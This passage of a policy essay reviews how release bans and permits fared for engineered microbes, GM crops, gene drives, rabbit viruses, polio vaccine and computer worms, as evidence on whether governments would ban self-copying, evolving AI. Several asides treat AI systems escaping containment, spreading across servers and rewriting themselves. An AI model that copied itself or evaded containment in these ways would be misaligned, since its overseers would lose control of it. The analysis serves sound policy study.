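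The activist Jeremy Rifkin, his Foundation on Economic Trends and other environmental groups sued in September 1983. A district judge stopped the Berkeley experiment in May 1984, a week before it was due to start, and barred the NIH from approving any other release. On 27 February 1985 the appeals court upheld the order against the experiment but lifted the bar on approving other releases.

On appeal, the D.C. Circuit objected to how little the NIH had thought about the bacteria spreading. The committee's minutes covered this in one sentence, taken almost word for word from the scientists' proposal, which said that insects or wind might carry some cells away but few would survive. The court said the NIH had not considered what those few might do. The objection is sound because bacteria multiply, so a small number of survivors is not necessarily as reassuring as a small amount of a chemical.

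The university argued that bacteria without the ice protein already existed in nature and that scientists had used chemically produced mutants without harm. This was its best argument, but the scientists had weakened it by writing in their proposal that the engineered strain would be more stable and more competitive than the chemical mutants. One of the three judges, George MacKinnon, agreed with the outcome but thought the experiment posed no risk. He warned that it would be a "national catastrophe" if lawsuits crippled the new science by delaying it.

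The ruling made permits slower and better documented but didn't restore the 1976 ban. It rested on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of what they approve but still lets them approve it once they have done so properly. In February 1984, a House subcommittee had recommended a stricter measure, a moratorium on approvals until a panel from several agencies could review each one. It called release a "low probability, high consequence risk."

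### The rooftop test

Meanwhile, a small company in Oakland, Advanced Genetic Sciences, was developing its own version of ice-minus under the name Frostban. Since it planned to sell the bacteria as a pesticide, it applied to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which granted the first permit to release an engineered microbe on 14 November 1985. EPA (1985) gave four main reasons: the altered bacteria would have no competitive advantage on plants outside the plot, few would drift away, those that did would be far outnumbered by natural ones, and neither strain caused plant disease.

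For this first release, the permit allowed the company to spray 2,400 strawberry plants on a fifth of an acre, with 15 metres of bare soil around them. Workers had to wear protective clothing and use low-pressure sprayers that made the droplets settle quickly. An EPA observer would watch, and the company would take samples inside and outside the plot for up to a year, or possibly longer.

The company had already taken the bacteria outdoors. The Office of Technology Assessment, another adviser to Congress, reported in 1988 that the company had injected the bacteria into some 50 fruit trees on the roof of its headquarters about a year before the news came out in February 1986. The company was checking whether the bacteria caused disease, a test the EPA had demanded. One tree developed a canker, which the company left out of its permit application.

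The EPA suspended the permit and proposed a $20,000 fine. The Christian Science Monitor's *EPA sends biotech industry a warning to obey federal rules* reported the agency's charge that the company had "knowingly falsified" its application. The EPA later reduced the fine to $13,000 and the charge to failing to describe the test method in enough detail. The Los Angeles Times' *EPA Should Have Been Notified of Bacteria Test, Official Admits* reported that a company executive told a House subcommittee the researchers had not considered this a field test because they thought the trees could contain the bacteria. He conceded that the company should have told the EPA.

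Both sides knew the bacteria were inside a tree on a roof. The misunderstanding, if it was one, was about whether that counted as containment or release. A legal ban has to settle such questions in advance, because people who want to run an experiment will tend to settle them in their own favour.

Other researchers also went ahead without approval:

- In 1984 Texan scientists tested an engineered pig vaccine without consulting their local biosafety committees. The NIH faulted them but admitted that its own ambiguous guidelines had contributed, according to *Pending and Potential Planned Introductions of Genetically Engineered Organisms*, an appendix to the 1988 report.
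- In July 1986 the Pan American Health Organization gave 20 cattle in Argentina an engineered rabies vaccine from the Wistar Institute in Philadelphia. Argentina's government learned of the trial two months later from a letter by an Argentine trainee, and barred further tests. The NIH found no violation of its guidelines, after Wistar assured it that the money for the trial was private.
- In June 1987 Gary Strobel, a plant pathologist at Montana State University, began a trial of engineered bacteria against Dutch elm disease on 14 trees. The EPA learned of it only when it wrote to ask for more information and Strobel replied that he had already started. He later cut down the trees himself.

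Inspectors discovered none of these three trials. The penalties under the pesticide law were weak deterrents, since the EPA could give Strobel no more than a written warning and could fine companies at most $5,000 for each offence. Advanced Genetic Sciences suffered far more from exposure than from the fine, because it lost its permit for almost a year and became a target for opponents of the technology.

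### The first approved releases

The first approved releases drew very different reactions. On 30 May 1986 the company Agracetus planted 200 modified tobacco seedlings in Middleton, Wisconsin. The Office of Technology Assessment calls this the first authorised planting of a genetically altered crop. Even Rifkin's foundation did not fight it. Rifkin said plants generally posed less risk than microbes because people could contain them more easily.

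Trials of the ice-minus bacteria met more resistance. Monterey County, where Advanced Genetic Sciences had planned its trial, used its power over land use to ban such experiments, first for 45 days and later for a year. The company moved to Contra Costa County, whose supervisors allowed the trial. On 24 April 1987 it sprayed the bacteria on its strawberries near Brentwood, although vandals had uprooted many of the plants hours earlier. Five days later the Berkeley scientists planted treated potatoes near Tulelake, on the Oregon border. Growers there feared that buyers would boycott their crops, and vandals attacked that plot too.

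The local ban thus only moved the release from Monterey to another part of California. If the bacteria could have spread as opponents feared, the ban would have done little to protect Monterey.

By then a permit system had replaced the ban. In 1984 the Reagan administration decided to require federal oversight of all outdoor tests. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation, which funds journalists, the administration wanted to satisfy public pressure while heading off new laws that might make the country lose its lead in biotechnology. The Coordinated Framework of June 1986 divided oversight among existing agencies under existing statutes. The Department of Agriculture (USDA), which oversees crops, stated that engineered products would not differ fundamentally from conventional ones. GAO's *Biotechnology* (1988), a report by Congress's auditors, confirmed that no law dealt specifically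 with engineered organisms, and that the USDA and the EPA had exempted some categories from review.

The public did not demand a ban either. In a 1987 survey for the Office of Technology Assessment, 77% of respondents agreed that the potential danger of altered cells and microbes made strict regulation necessary, but 55% agreed that people had greatly exaggerated the risks of genetic engineering. Permits are consistent with both opinions. *Public Fears Factored Into Gene-Altered Bacteria Tests*, in the Los Angeles Times, quotes an executive of Advanced Genetic Sciences as saying that "Frostban was applied and the world didn't stop". It reports that similar tests attracted little attention within a year of the Brentwood trial.

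That is true, but one year without a disaster was weak evidence about rare disasters. Rifkin wanted a worldwide moratorium until scientists knew more about long-term effects, because nobody could recall an organism once it had established itself. Rebecca Goldburg of the Environmental Defense Fund thought regulators could assess each test on its own merits. Regulators took Goldburg's view, and the record so far supports them. Lewis found no documented harm to public health from recombinant DNA in the 34 years after Asilomar.

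The permit system relied on releasing organisms in steps. A developer would start in a greenhouse, then move to a small isolated plot, then to larger fields and other crops, and finally to the market. Each step was supposed to produce the evidence for the next. This works only if someone can tell where the organism has gone. BioTechnica, a Massachusetts company, postponed a trial in August 1987 after concluding that it could not distinguish its altered soil bacteria from common ones. Scientists in Oxford avoided this problem in 1986 by giving a virus a genetic marker, and Monsanto tested a bacterium designed to change colour.

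The rules also depended heavily on how scientists made an organism. Ciba-Geigy needed permission in 1986 for a small trial of tobacco that it had engineered to withstand the weedkiller atrazine. Two years earlier, Canadians had planted 30,000 acres of oilseed rape with the same kind of resistance, which breeders had obtained by crossing the crop with a wild relative. A rule on evolving AI that covered only one method of producing it would similarly miss evolving AI produced by other methods.

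### Europe: a permit system that stopped issuing permits

The European Union (EU) has required permits for release since 1990 and has never formally banned it. Its current law, Directive 2001/18/EC, requires anyone who wants to release a modified organism to submit a risk assessment and get consent from the authorities. Permission to market a product lasts at most ten years before renewal, and the permit holder must monitor the product. The directive also includes the step-by-step principle, under which developers may reduce containment and increase the scale of release only if an evaluation of the earlier steps shows that it is safe to continue.

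However, the EU then approved no new genetically modified products for more than five years. It authorised the last ones under the old rules in October 1998, when the crisis over mad cow disease had badly damaged trust in food regulators. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. The next approval, for imports of a sweetcorn, came in May 2004.

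While the pause lasted, the permit system amounted to a ban. The United States, Canada and Argentina, all large exporters of modified crops, challenged it at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the EU had operated a de facto moratorium and had caused "undue delay" in deciding on applications. The panel did not decide whether modified foods were safe or question the EU's right to require approval.

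The Cartagena Protocol, adopted in January 2000, gives importing countries a firmer legal basis for refusing modified organisms. Before the first shipment of a living modified organism intended for release, the exporter must obtain the agreement of the importing country, which may refuse on precautionary grounds. The protocol came into force in September 2003 and has more than 170 parties, but the three countries that sued the EU are not parties, so it mostly binds countries that were already cautious.

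European governments have remained cautious about cultivation. Since 2015 they have been able to forbid their farmers to grow a modified crop even if the EU has approved it, and more than half have done so. Only one such crop, an insect-resistant maize, is grown commercially in the EU, mostly in Spain. But Europe imports large quantities of modified soya, which its farmers feed to their animals. Governments thus restricted cultivation, since this did them little harm, while allowing imports that their farmers needed.

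The EU is loosening its rules for plants made with new genomic techniques, such as precise gene editing. In July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that edited organisms fall under the 2001 directive. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a law that would exempt edited plants from most of the directive's requirements if conventional breeding could have produced similar changes. Plants with more extensive changes would still need a permit. The new rules are due to apply two years after the law enters into force, so edited plants remain under the old rules in late 2026.

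### Crops that got out

Permits did not prevent accidents. In August 2006 the USDA announced that testing in the rice trade had found traces of an unapproved rice, LLRICE601, in the US long-grain harvest. Bayer's predecessor had tested this herbicide-tolerant variety in fields between 1998 and 2001 and then dropped it. A long investigation failed to establish how the contamination had happened. Importing countries closed their markets or required tests, and in 2011 Bayer agreed to pay US farmers up to $750 million. In November 2006 the USDA declared the rice safe and lifted its restrictions, which made the rice legal but did not remove it from the supply.

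In 2013 an Oregon farmer sprayed a fallow field with glyphosate, the weedkiller sold as Roundup, and noticed that some wheat plants survived. Laboratory tests showed that they carried a Monsanto gene for resistance, which no country had approved for commercial wheat. Monsanto's last field trials in Oregon had ended in 2001. Japan and South Korea suspended some purchases, and Monsanto later settled with farmers for about $2.4 million. The USDA closed its investigation in 2014 without finding out how the wheat got there.

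Gardeners had been buying genetically modified orange petunias for years before anyone knew that the plants needed a permit. Teemu Teeri, a Finnish plant scientist, discovered them by chance in 2015, when he noticed some at Helsinki's railway station and remembered a German experiment of the 1980s that had produced the colour with a maize gene. Tests confirmed the connection. In the spring of 2017 Finland and then other countries told sellers to withdraw the flowers, and growers destroyed large numbers of plants.

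In all three cases, people discovered the escape years later, and the discovery depended on a buyer's test, an observant farmer or a scientist with a good memory. Other escapes have probably gone unnoticed, especially of plants that look like the rest of the field. The sums involved also varied enormously. Bayer paid far more than any regulator's fine, mainly because customers refused the rice.

Rice, wheat and petunias are fairly easy to withdraw, because they rarely survive for long without farmers or gardeners. A grass that Scotts, a lawn-care company, engineered for golf courses was harder to withdraw. It escaped from trial and seed fields in Oregon and Idaho in the early 2000s, spread along irrigation ditches and crossed with wild relatives. In 2007 Scotts agreed to pay a $500,000 penalty. Years of efforts to control the grass did not eradicate it, and in 2017 the USDA lifted its restrictions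 on this plant as well.

The harm was modest, since resistant grass in a ditch is only a nuisance. But these cases give reason to doubt that a ban would be effective. Companies with permits, reputations to protect and expensive lawyers still lost track of their organisms, and twice the government responded by legalising what had escaped.

### Gene drives

A gene drive, unlike most modified crops, is designed to spread. A parent normally passes a given copy of a gene to about half its offspring. A typical engineered drive cuts the matching chromosome that the animal inherited from its other parent, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into the gap. Nearly all offspring then inherit the drive, so it can spread through a population even if it harms the animals that carry it. Researchers hope to use gene drives to suppress the mosquitoes that transmit malaria, which kills about 600,000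 people a year.

Step-by-step release is much harder for gene drives that spread on their own, because a small trial may not stay small. The first field test could also be the full release. Researchers have suggested starting on remote islands or building drives that die out after some generations. Evolution might also stop a drive, because mosquitoes with a mutation at the site the drive cuts would be immune to it and leave more offspring. That would limit the damage from a mistake, but nobody could rely on it to undo a release.

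More than 160 organisations called for a moratorium on gene drives in December 2016, at a meeting of the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, the parent treaty of the Cartagena Protocol. The parties refused then and again in November 2018. They instead asked governments in 2018 to take a precautionary approach and to consider a release only after a case-by-case risk assessment and with measures in place to manage the risks. Governments should also, where appropriate, obtain the consent of indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected. This is the outline of a permit regime in which each country makes its own decision, even though mosquitoes carrying a gene drive could spread to other countries.

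Governments can withdraw permission quickly, as Burkina Faso's did. Target Malaria, a research group with Gates Foundation funding, released modified male mosquitoes there in 2019 and again in August 2025. Neither strain carried a gene drive, but the releases were a step towards one, intended partly to build experience and trust. Later in August 2025 the government ended the whole project and ordered its samples destroyed. Opponents had attacked both the technology and its foreign backers, so it is hard to tell how much fear of a self-spreading organism influenced the decision, and how much suspicion of outsiders did.

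In October 2025 the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments and conservation groups, voted on a moratorium on releasing genetically engineered wild species, including those with gene drives. The motion failed by one vote, and the members instead adopted a policy that favours case-by-case assessment. Neither text would have bound any government, but the close vote shows that a ban has substantial support even among people who might want to use the technology to save endangered species.

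The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity met again in October 2026, in Yerevan. The convention's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) reports that they adopted decisions on synthetic biology and on assessing the risks of living modified organisms. They have usually discussed gene drives under these two headings.

Governments have repeatedly declined to ban gene drives internationally, even though these should be the best biological case for the prediction, since they copy themselves through wild populations and are very hard to recall. Governments are reluctant to forbid a release in advance partly because it might save many lives. No engineered drive is known to be in the wild, but that is partly because scientists are still developing them and have chosen to go slowly.

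### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life uses almost only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such a bacterium might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, because those defences recognise molecules by their shape. Viruses and many other natural enemies of bacteria might also be unable to attack it. The scientists estimated that building one was at least a decade away.

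The scientists, some of whom had worked towards mirror cells themselves, asked that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that they would be safe, and that funders refuse to support attempts to do so. Like the 1976 ban, their proposal would forbid something that nobody can yet do and no company sells. But it would ban building the bacteria as well as releasing them, because the scientists did not trust any containment to hold indefinitely against accidents and deliberate misuse.

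## Rabbit viruses: evolving organisms released by governments and by lawbreakers

Australia released myxoma virus in 1950 and a second virus in 1996 to kill rabbits. Both viruses spread by themselves and evolve in the wild, and nobody can recall them. Private citizens illegally released the first in France and the second in New Zealand. The viruses are natural organisms, so they fall outside Freitas's forecast about nonbiological replicators. But they are a real example of the ecosystem scenario, because no breeder selects them.

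### Australia's release

Wild rabbits spread across Australia from a small group that arrived from Britain in 1859. By 1950 they probably numbered in the hundreds of millions, and they competed with livestock, ruined crops and eroded the soil. Myxoma virus causes only a mild skin growth in its natural host, a South American rabbit, but it causes a deadly disease, myxomatosis, in European rabbits.

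*Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*, a scientific review, dates the first proposal to use myxoma virus in Australia to 1918. Early field trials failed because researchers tried the virus in very dry country without the mosquitoes or other biting insects it needs to travel far. Researchers also tested it on Australian wildlife and humans, according to *Deliberate introduction of the European rabbit, Oryctolagus cuniculus, into Australia*.

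In December 1950 the virus spread from one or more trial sites in the Murray Valley, where floods had given mosquitoes plenty of places to breed. Over the summer it crossed vast areas of the south-east, probably helped by landholders who moved infected rabbits. Scientists who drove for days through once-infested country saw only occasional survivors and guessed that tens of millions of rabbits had died. The following season, widespread campaigns were run to inoculate more rabbits with the virus, which also reached Tasmania and Western Australia.

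This case counts against the political reading of the prediction. Rabbits were an expensive pest and the virus seemed to harm nothing else, so the government released it. The government continued the releases even after scientists found that the virus was changing.

### What Fenner measured

The virologist Frank Fenner and colleagues collected virus from wild rabbits over the following decades and tested how deadly it was. They injected low doses of each sample into small groups of laboratory rabbits, usually five or six. A group that small can't distinguish a death rate of 99% from one of 95%, so they also measured how long the rabbits lived. They sorted the samples into grades, and later split the third grade in two:

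| Virulence grade | Infected rabbits that died | Average survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 13 days or less |
| 2 | 95–99% | 14–16 days |
| 3A | 90–95% | 17–22 days |
| 3B | 70–90% | 23–29 days |
| 4 | 50–70% | 29–50 days |
| 5 | Under 50% | Not determined |

The strain Australia released was grade 1 and killed about 99.8% of infected rabbits. *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents* notes that slightly milder strains dominated in the wild within two years, even though people were still releasing the deadly one. Grade 3 strains then remained the most common for about 30 years.

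The change occurred because mosquitoes pick up the virus from sores on a rabbit's skin, so a strain that kills its rabbit in ten days has less time to spread than one that takes a month. A very mild strain also spreads poorly, because the rabbit's immune system soon suppresses it. In transmission experiments with laboratory rabbits, grade 4 strains spread most effectively.

The rabbits were evolving too. At Lake Urana in New South Wales, researchers caught young rabbits that had never had the disease and infected them with one standard strain. Over seven yearly outbreaks, the share that died fell from 90% to 26%. Because the strain was the same each time, the change had to come from the rabbits. Researchers had used laboratory rabbits in a similar way, as a fixed test for changes in the virus.

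Runaway replicators do not necessarily grow harmless with time. Selection favoured strains that spread well, and for a while those happened to be milder. Once the rabbits became resistant, a mild strain no longer lasted long enough in the skin to spread well. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* describes strains from the 1990s that caused the immune system to collapse, some of which killed laboratory rabbits faster than the original virus had. By the early 21st century, most strains researchers tested were more virulent than the one Australia released.

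Wild rabbits died at lower rates than those because they had become resistant. PestSmart (2020), an Australian guide to pest control, reports that the death rate among infected rabbits fell from about 99% to about 50%, then stabilised as the virus and the rabbits adapted to each other. Even so, by one estimate the rabbit population in the early 1990s was only about 5% of its former level in farming areas and 25% in the dry rangelands. Australia lost control of how the virus evolved, but still got most of the reduction in rabbits it wanted for 40 years.

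### One landowner and a continent

On 14 June 1952 Paul-Félix Armand-Delille, angry about the damage rabbits were doing to his estate in France, inoculated two of them with myxoma virus. No European government decided to release the virus. Futility Closet's *Hare Remover* (2009), a popular account, states that 98% of Armand-Delille's rabbits were dead within six weeks.

The virus escaped the estate. Amusing Planet's *Paul-Félix Armand-Delille* (2024) reports that it killed nearly half of France's wild rabbits and a third of its domestic ones within a year, and that the number hunters shot had fallen by 98% by 1956–57. It spread to Belgium, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, Spain and Britain. The Independent traces its arrival in Britain to the night of 11 August 1953, when a strong wind was blowing from France and a layer of warm air lay over the Channel. Some British farmers then spread it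 on purpose.

People disagreed about whether this was a disaster. In 1954 Scientific American's *The Rabbit Plague* called the disease a blessing in Australia, where rabbits were pests, and a calamity in Europe, where people cherished them as game. French farmers and foresters were grateful to Armand-Delille, while hunters condemned him.

The courts were lenient. According to Amusing Planet, they convicted him in January 1955 and fined him 5,000 francs, then worth about $14. Futility Closet puts the penalty at one franc. Both report that he later received a medal with his portrait on one side and a dead rabbit on the other. Even a severe sentence would have come too late to protect anyone's rabbits, but such a light one also gave other landowners little reason to fear punishment for doing the same.

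### The escape from Wardang Island

As myxoma virus became less effective, Australia looked for other ways to control rabbits. In 1984 farmed rabbits in China began dying of an unknown illness, which scientists later named rabbit haemorrhagic disease. It kills most adult rabbits within about two days. Australia imported the virus under quarantine in 1991, and New Zealand shared the cost of the research. Both governments agreed to a field trial on Wardang Island, off South Australia.

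*Rabbit haemorrhagic disease and the biological control of wild rabbits* (Cooke and Fenner, 2002) describes elaborate precautions. Researchers kept the rabbits behind double fences inside an electrified outer fence, and cleared all rabbits from a 300-metre strip around it. Staff changed their clothes and disinfected their boots whenever they crossed a barrier. They treated burrows with insecticide, trapped flies, and fitted every rabbit with a radio collar to find and remove its carcass within a day. They also kept some pens of uninfected rabbits to warn them if the virus spread.

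The trial began in March 1995. The virus appeared in the alarm pens in July and again in September. On 29 September staff found a dead rabbit outside the quarantine area, and on 12 October they found another on the mainland, about 5 km away. South Australia had planned for this and began killing rabbits nearby, but before the end of the month the virus had turned up more than 300 km inland. In early November the authorities gave up trying to stop it. *Rabbit haemorrhagic disease*, a later reconstruction, estimates that the virus had reached the mainland on 1 October, 11 days before anyone found it there.

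Flies probably carried the virus off the island. The escape coincided with the first warm days of spring, when bushflies arrived on the island in large numbers, and the wind was blowing in the right direction to take them back. Laboratory tests later showed that flies fed on infected liver left droppings that could infect a rabbit. The evidence is circumstantial, though Cooke and Fenner consider it strong.

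The trial had suggested that the virus spread rather poorly, since the 14 rabbits that researchers inoculated infected only 13 others. That result was accurate for rabbits that met each other or briefly touched a carcass, but the experiment was partly designed to suppress the route that mattered most, so containment made the virus look less contagious than it was. A sealed test of an AI system could mislead in the same way if it blocked the main channel through which the system would spread.

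Australian ministers approved the virus unanimously, and in September 1996 it became a registered pest control agent. Official releases began that October, often in places where the virus had already arrived by itself or where people had taken it without permission. The purpose of the research was to prepare for a release, so it would be unfair to say that the escape forced the government to change its mind. But the virus had already escaped by the time the public could comment on whether to release it.

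### New Zealand refuses, and farmers release it anyway

New Zealand is a better test of a ban, because its government refused to allow the virus in. A group that included regional councils applied to import it in mid-1996, and Peter O'Hara, the deputy director-general of agriculture, turned the application down on 2 July 1997.

According to the Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment's *The Rabbit Calicivirus Disease (RCD) Saga* (1998), O'Hara gave three reasons for refusing: scientists poorly understood how the disease spread, it might not work well, and the applicants' plan for managing it was inadequate. He had also considered whether the virus might mutate and cause harm, whether it threatened humans or other species, and whether predators would eat more native animals if rabbits became scarce, but concluded that none of these was a sufficient reason to refuse. The refusal therefore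 had little to do with a fear of evolution, so even this case only weakly supports the prediction that governments would ban evolving replicators because they are uncontrollable.

Farmers had apparently smuggled the virus in before O'Hara announced his decision. In New Zealand Geographic's *A virus to cure a plague*, several of them describe how they produced and spread it. Nobody could grow the virus in a laboratory dish, so the farmers caught wild rabbits, injected them and waited two days for them to die. Then they put the organs through a kitchen blender and spread the liquid on carrots and oats. Donald Young, who farmed near Cromwell, built a centrifuge from a length of pipe and a workshop grinder. He and his wife tried to infect as many rabbits as possible before the authorities found out.

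In August, council staff inspecting Young's farm before a poisoning operation found dead and dying rabbits. The ministry confirmed the disease seven weeks after the refusal, following weeks of rumours. It sent up helicopters, restricted four farms and had the police search cars at roadblocks. But the Otago Daily Times' *1997* (1997) reported that ministry staff were already saying privately that eradication would be impossible.

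The state then changed the law to fit what had happened:

- In September 1997 the government made it legal to possess and spread the virus.
- In December the New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Permitting Certain Actions in Relation to RCD* (1997) permitted "all persons" to release the virus among wild rabbits, multiply it and sell it.
- In March 1998 the Parliament of New Zealand's *Biosecurity (Rabbit Calicivirus) Amendment Act 1998* (1998) declared that the virus had counted as established since 24 September 1997, and that the regulations issued that September had been valid all along.

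Importing an unwanted organism carried a penalty of up to five years in prison. Years later, an NZ Herald columnist complained that nobody had even been reprimanded. When the farmers told their story, about 11 years after the release, they first wanted to know whether doing so would get them prosecuted. The journalist had already checked with the head of the biosecurity agency and could assure them that it would not.

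### Why the ban failed

The release surprised few people who knew the farmers. In 1985 the chairman of the national pest control council had predicted in *Illegal introduction of virus?* that somebody would smuggle in myxoma virus if the government did not introduce it. Lockwood Smith, the minister of agriculture in 1997, warned O'Hara that farmers would now probably smuggle in the new virus.

The Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment blamed 18 years of policy. The government had gradually withdrawn its subsidies for killing rabbits and left farmers with the whole cost. In 1991–92, 72% of farms in the worst areas were spending more than they earned. One large station was spending $120,000 a year on poisoning and shooting rabbits. Young told New Zealand Geographic that his choice was to get the virus or go bankrupt. Meanwhile, ministers kept praising biological control and paying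 for research on the virus, so farmers expected to get it.

The commissioner drew on research by the psychologist Tom Tyler, who distinguished between obeying a law out of fear of punishment and obeying it out of a belief that it is fair. Biosecurity law relies on people believing it is fair, because inspectors can't search everyone who might carry a small tube of liquid. In the commissioner's words, such laws "have to be self policing". New Zealand substantially increased its penalties, but the commissioner doubted that this would deter the next smuggler.

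This explanation is plausible, though it is based on a review of documents and personal experience, not a formal consultation. It also makes the farmers who broke the ban sound more typical than they were. The group that had applied for the virus condemned the illegal release, and other farmers with rabbits didn't smuggle anything. The ban failed because a few people were enough to break it, and their neighbours were then glad to help. A company that believed a forbidden AI would save it from bankruptcy would be in a similar position to Young, and might not need help from others.

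### Whether anyone could undo it

Rabbit viruses have been contained under favourable conditions. In December 1988 a shipment of frozen meat from China brought rabbit haemorrhagic disease to Mexico, and the authorities eradicated it. Cooke and Fenner explain that this was possible because Mexico has no wild European rabbits, so the virus could not persist in the wild once it was gone from farms. When New Zealand tried myxoma virus in 1952, the virus died out because there was no suitable insect to spread it.

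Where wild rabbits and insects were plentiful, nobody managed to eradicate either virus. Australian scientists couldn't even replace the evolved myxoma strains with a deadlier one. When they experimentally released the strain that had devastated Europe's rabbits, the local strains outcompeted it.

The worst of the killing ended because the rabbits adapted. By 2007, rabbits in New Zealand were showing signs of immunity to the second virus and some farmers had gone back to poison, according to *Rabbits*, an article in Te Ara, the country's official encyclopedia. Australia's governments had watched two rabbit viruses evolve for decades, and they still released another strain in 2017 to deal with the same kind of problem.

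### A vaccine that evolves

Governments have also used evolving viruses in people, who can vote them out or sue them. They have given billions of doses of the oral polio vaccine, which contains live polioviruses that scientists have weakened. These viruses multiply in a child's gut and can spread to other people, which helps to immunise the neighbours. They also mutate, and where many people lack immunity, they can circulate long enough to regain the ability to paralyse.

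Governments accepted this because wild polio was worse. It was paralysing an estimated 350,000 children a year in 1988, and the vaccine is cheap, easy to give as drops in the mouth and good at stopping transmission. Governments became less tolerant as the benefit shrank. The United States, which no longer had wild polio, switched entirely to an injected vaccine made from killed virus in 2000.

In 2016 countries around the world withdrew the type 2 strain from the oral polio vaccine, because wild type 2 had disappeared and the vaccine strain was causing most of the outbreaks. But viruses that had evolved from that strain were still circulating, and they caused outbreaks among children born after the withdrawal, who had no immunity to them. Health workers had to fight these outbreaks with more type 2 vaccine, which started some new ones.

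Scientists then redesigned the type 2 vaccine virus to make it much less likely to regain its strength. The World Health Organization (WHO) authorised the new version for emergency use in 2020, but it has still caused a few outbreaks.

Vaccine-derived polio is now more common than wild polio. Paul (2026), in *Africa moves closer to polio-free future as detections fall 33%, WHO says*, reports 183 cases in the WHO's African region by September 2026, and a 33% fall in detections. Herriman (2026), in *Polio cases rise in Afghanistan*, counts 22 cases of wild polio worldwide by late August, after 52 in all of 2025. Almost no government treats these figures as a reason to ban the vaccine outright, because wild polio would paralyse far more children if it returned.

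### How far the comparison with AI goes

These viruses were easier to tolerate than an evolving AI would be. Before rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus was approved, researchers exposed 31 other species from Australia and New Zealand to it, and none became ill. A government could so be fairly confident that a mistake would harm only rabbits. An AI that can run on one rented server can usually run on many others, and those computers may serve hospitals, banks or anyone else. Governments' willingness to release rabbit viruses is therefore weak evidence that they would permit the release of self-copying AI.

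Even the narrow host range was less secure than it looked. A related virus, RHDV2, appeared in Australia in 2015 and later reached New Zealand. *New strain of rabbit calicivirus confirmed in New Zealand*, a notice from MPI, the ministry responsible for biosecurity, warned that the virus also affects hares.

The viruses also changed slowly enough for scientists to track the changes. Fenner could compare samples from one summer with samples from the next, and Australian rabbits took about a year to produce a new generation. An AI agent that rewrites its own instructions might go through many versions in a day.

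Software is also easier to copy. The New Zealand farmers needed live rabbits, needles and a blender to multiply their virus, and 17 of them admitted accidentally pricking themselves. Copying a program takes one command. But unlike a rabbit virus, which needs only rabbits, a large AI model needs powerful computers, and their owners can switch them off.

Finally, scientists knew a great deal about these viruses before they got out. They had watched rabbit haemorrhagic disease move through Europe for years and had sequenced the virus's whole genome. Effler (2015), reviewing Cooke's book in *Australia's War against Rabbits*, still counts the episode as a failure to contain a virus that people only thought they understood.

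## Computer worms and the law against self-copying code

A computer worm is a nonbiological replicator, and people have released many of them. As Freitas expected, governments forbid this, and in most of the world it is a crime to spread a worm without permission. But the laws punish breaking into computers and damaging them. The United States, Britain and Japan do not ban self-copying programs as such.

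### The Morris worm

In October 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, began writing a worm meant to expose poor security on computer networks without causing harm. According to the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991), the worm got into computers by exploiting flaws in two common network programs, guessing passwords, and using links that let users move between machines without a password.

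Morris wanted only one copy on each computer, because several would slow the machine down and reveal the worm, so he made it check for an existing copy before installing itself. Since a defender could have blocked the worm by faking a copy, he also made it install itself one time in seven even when it found one. He released it on 2 November from a computer at MIT, to hide where it came from, and soon found that he had badly underestimated how often it would reach computers that already had it. Computers filled up with copies and crashed. He and a friend at Harvard sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the network was too clogged to deliver them in time.

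The usual figure of 6,000 infected computers is little more than a guess. According to GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), it reportedly came from taking an estimate that the worm had infected 10% of the machines at MIT and applying that rate to the whole internet of about 60,000 computers. A Harvard researcher who questioned users put the number at 1,000 to 3,000 and the cost at between $100,000 and $10 million.

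Experts, mostly at universities, removed the worm from most sites within two days. Many sites had protected themselves by disconnecting from the network, which also cut them off from news of how to repair their computers. Some were still disconnected almost a month later.

No federal law dealt specifically with viruses or worms, and GAO noted that nobody had yet faced federal prosecution for one. Prosecutors charged Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which punished anyone who intentionally gained unauthorised access to certain computers and so caused losses of at least $1,000. Morris argued that he had not intended any loss, but the Second Circuit held that the Act required only that he intend the access.

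The Associated Press (1990) reported that prosecutors wanted the maximum sentence of five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. Morris got three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050, and he later became a professor at MIT.

The ruling is useful to anyone drafting a ban on release, because people who deliberately release a self-copying program can't excuse themselves by saying that it spread further than they planned. It wouldn't help against a laboratory whose system escaped by accident.

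### What the laws forbid

American law has since become broader and harsher. Anyone who knowingly transmits a program and thereby intentionally damages a computer without authorisation now faces up to ten years in prison for a first offence, and up to life if they knowingly or recklessly cause a death. The U.S. Code defines "damage" as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information.

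Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, as later amended, also covers people who are reckless. Someone who knowingly does an unauthorised act to a computer, and is reckless about whether it will impair the machine, can get up to ten years in prison. The maximum is life if the act causes or seriously risks certain grave harms, such as loss of life or serious damage to national security. It is also an offence to make a program intending it for use in such a crime, or to supply one believing that somebody will probably use it that way.

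Japan comes closest to banning the program itself. Its *Penal Code* (1907, English version from Japanese Law Translation) punishes people who create or provide a program that makes a computer act against its user's intention. The offense applies only if they have no legitimate grounds and intend the program to run on other people's computers. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, or two for acquiring or storing such a program.

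Japan created this offence only in 2011. Before then, writing or spreading a virus was legal there unless it led to another crime, such as destroying property or obstructing a business (Takara, 2022, *The objectivity requirement in crimes related to electronic or magnetic records*). The law now covers a program only if it acts against the intention of an ordinary user and society can't be expected to tolerate it.

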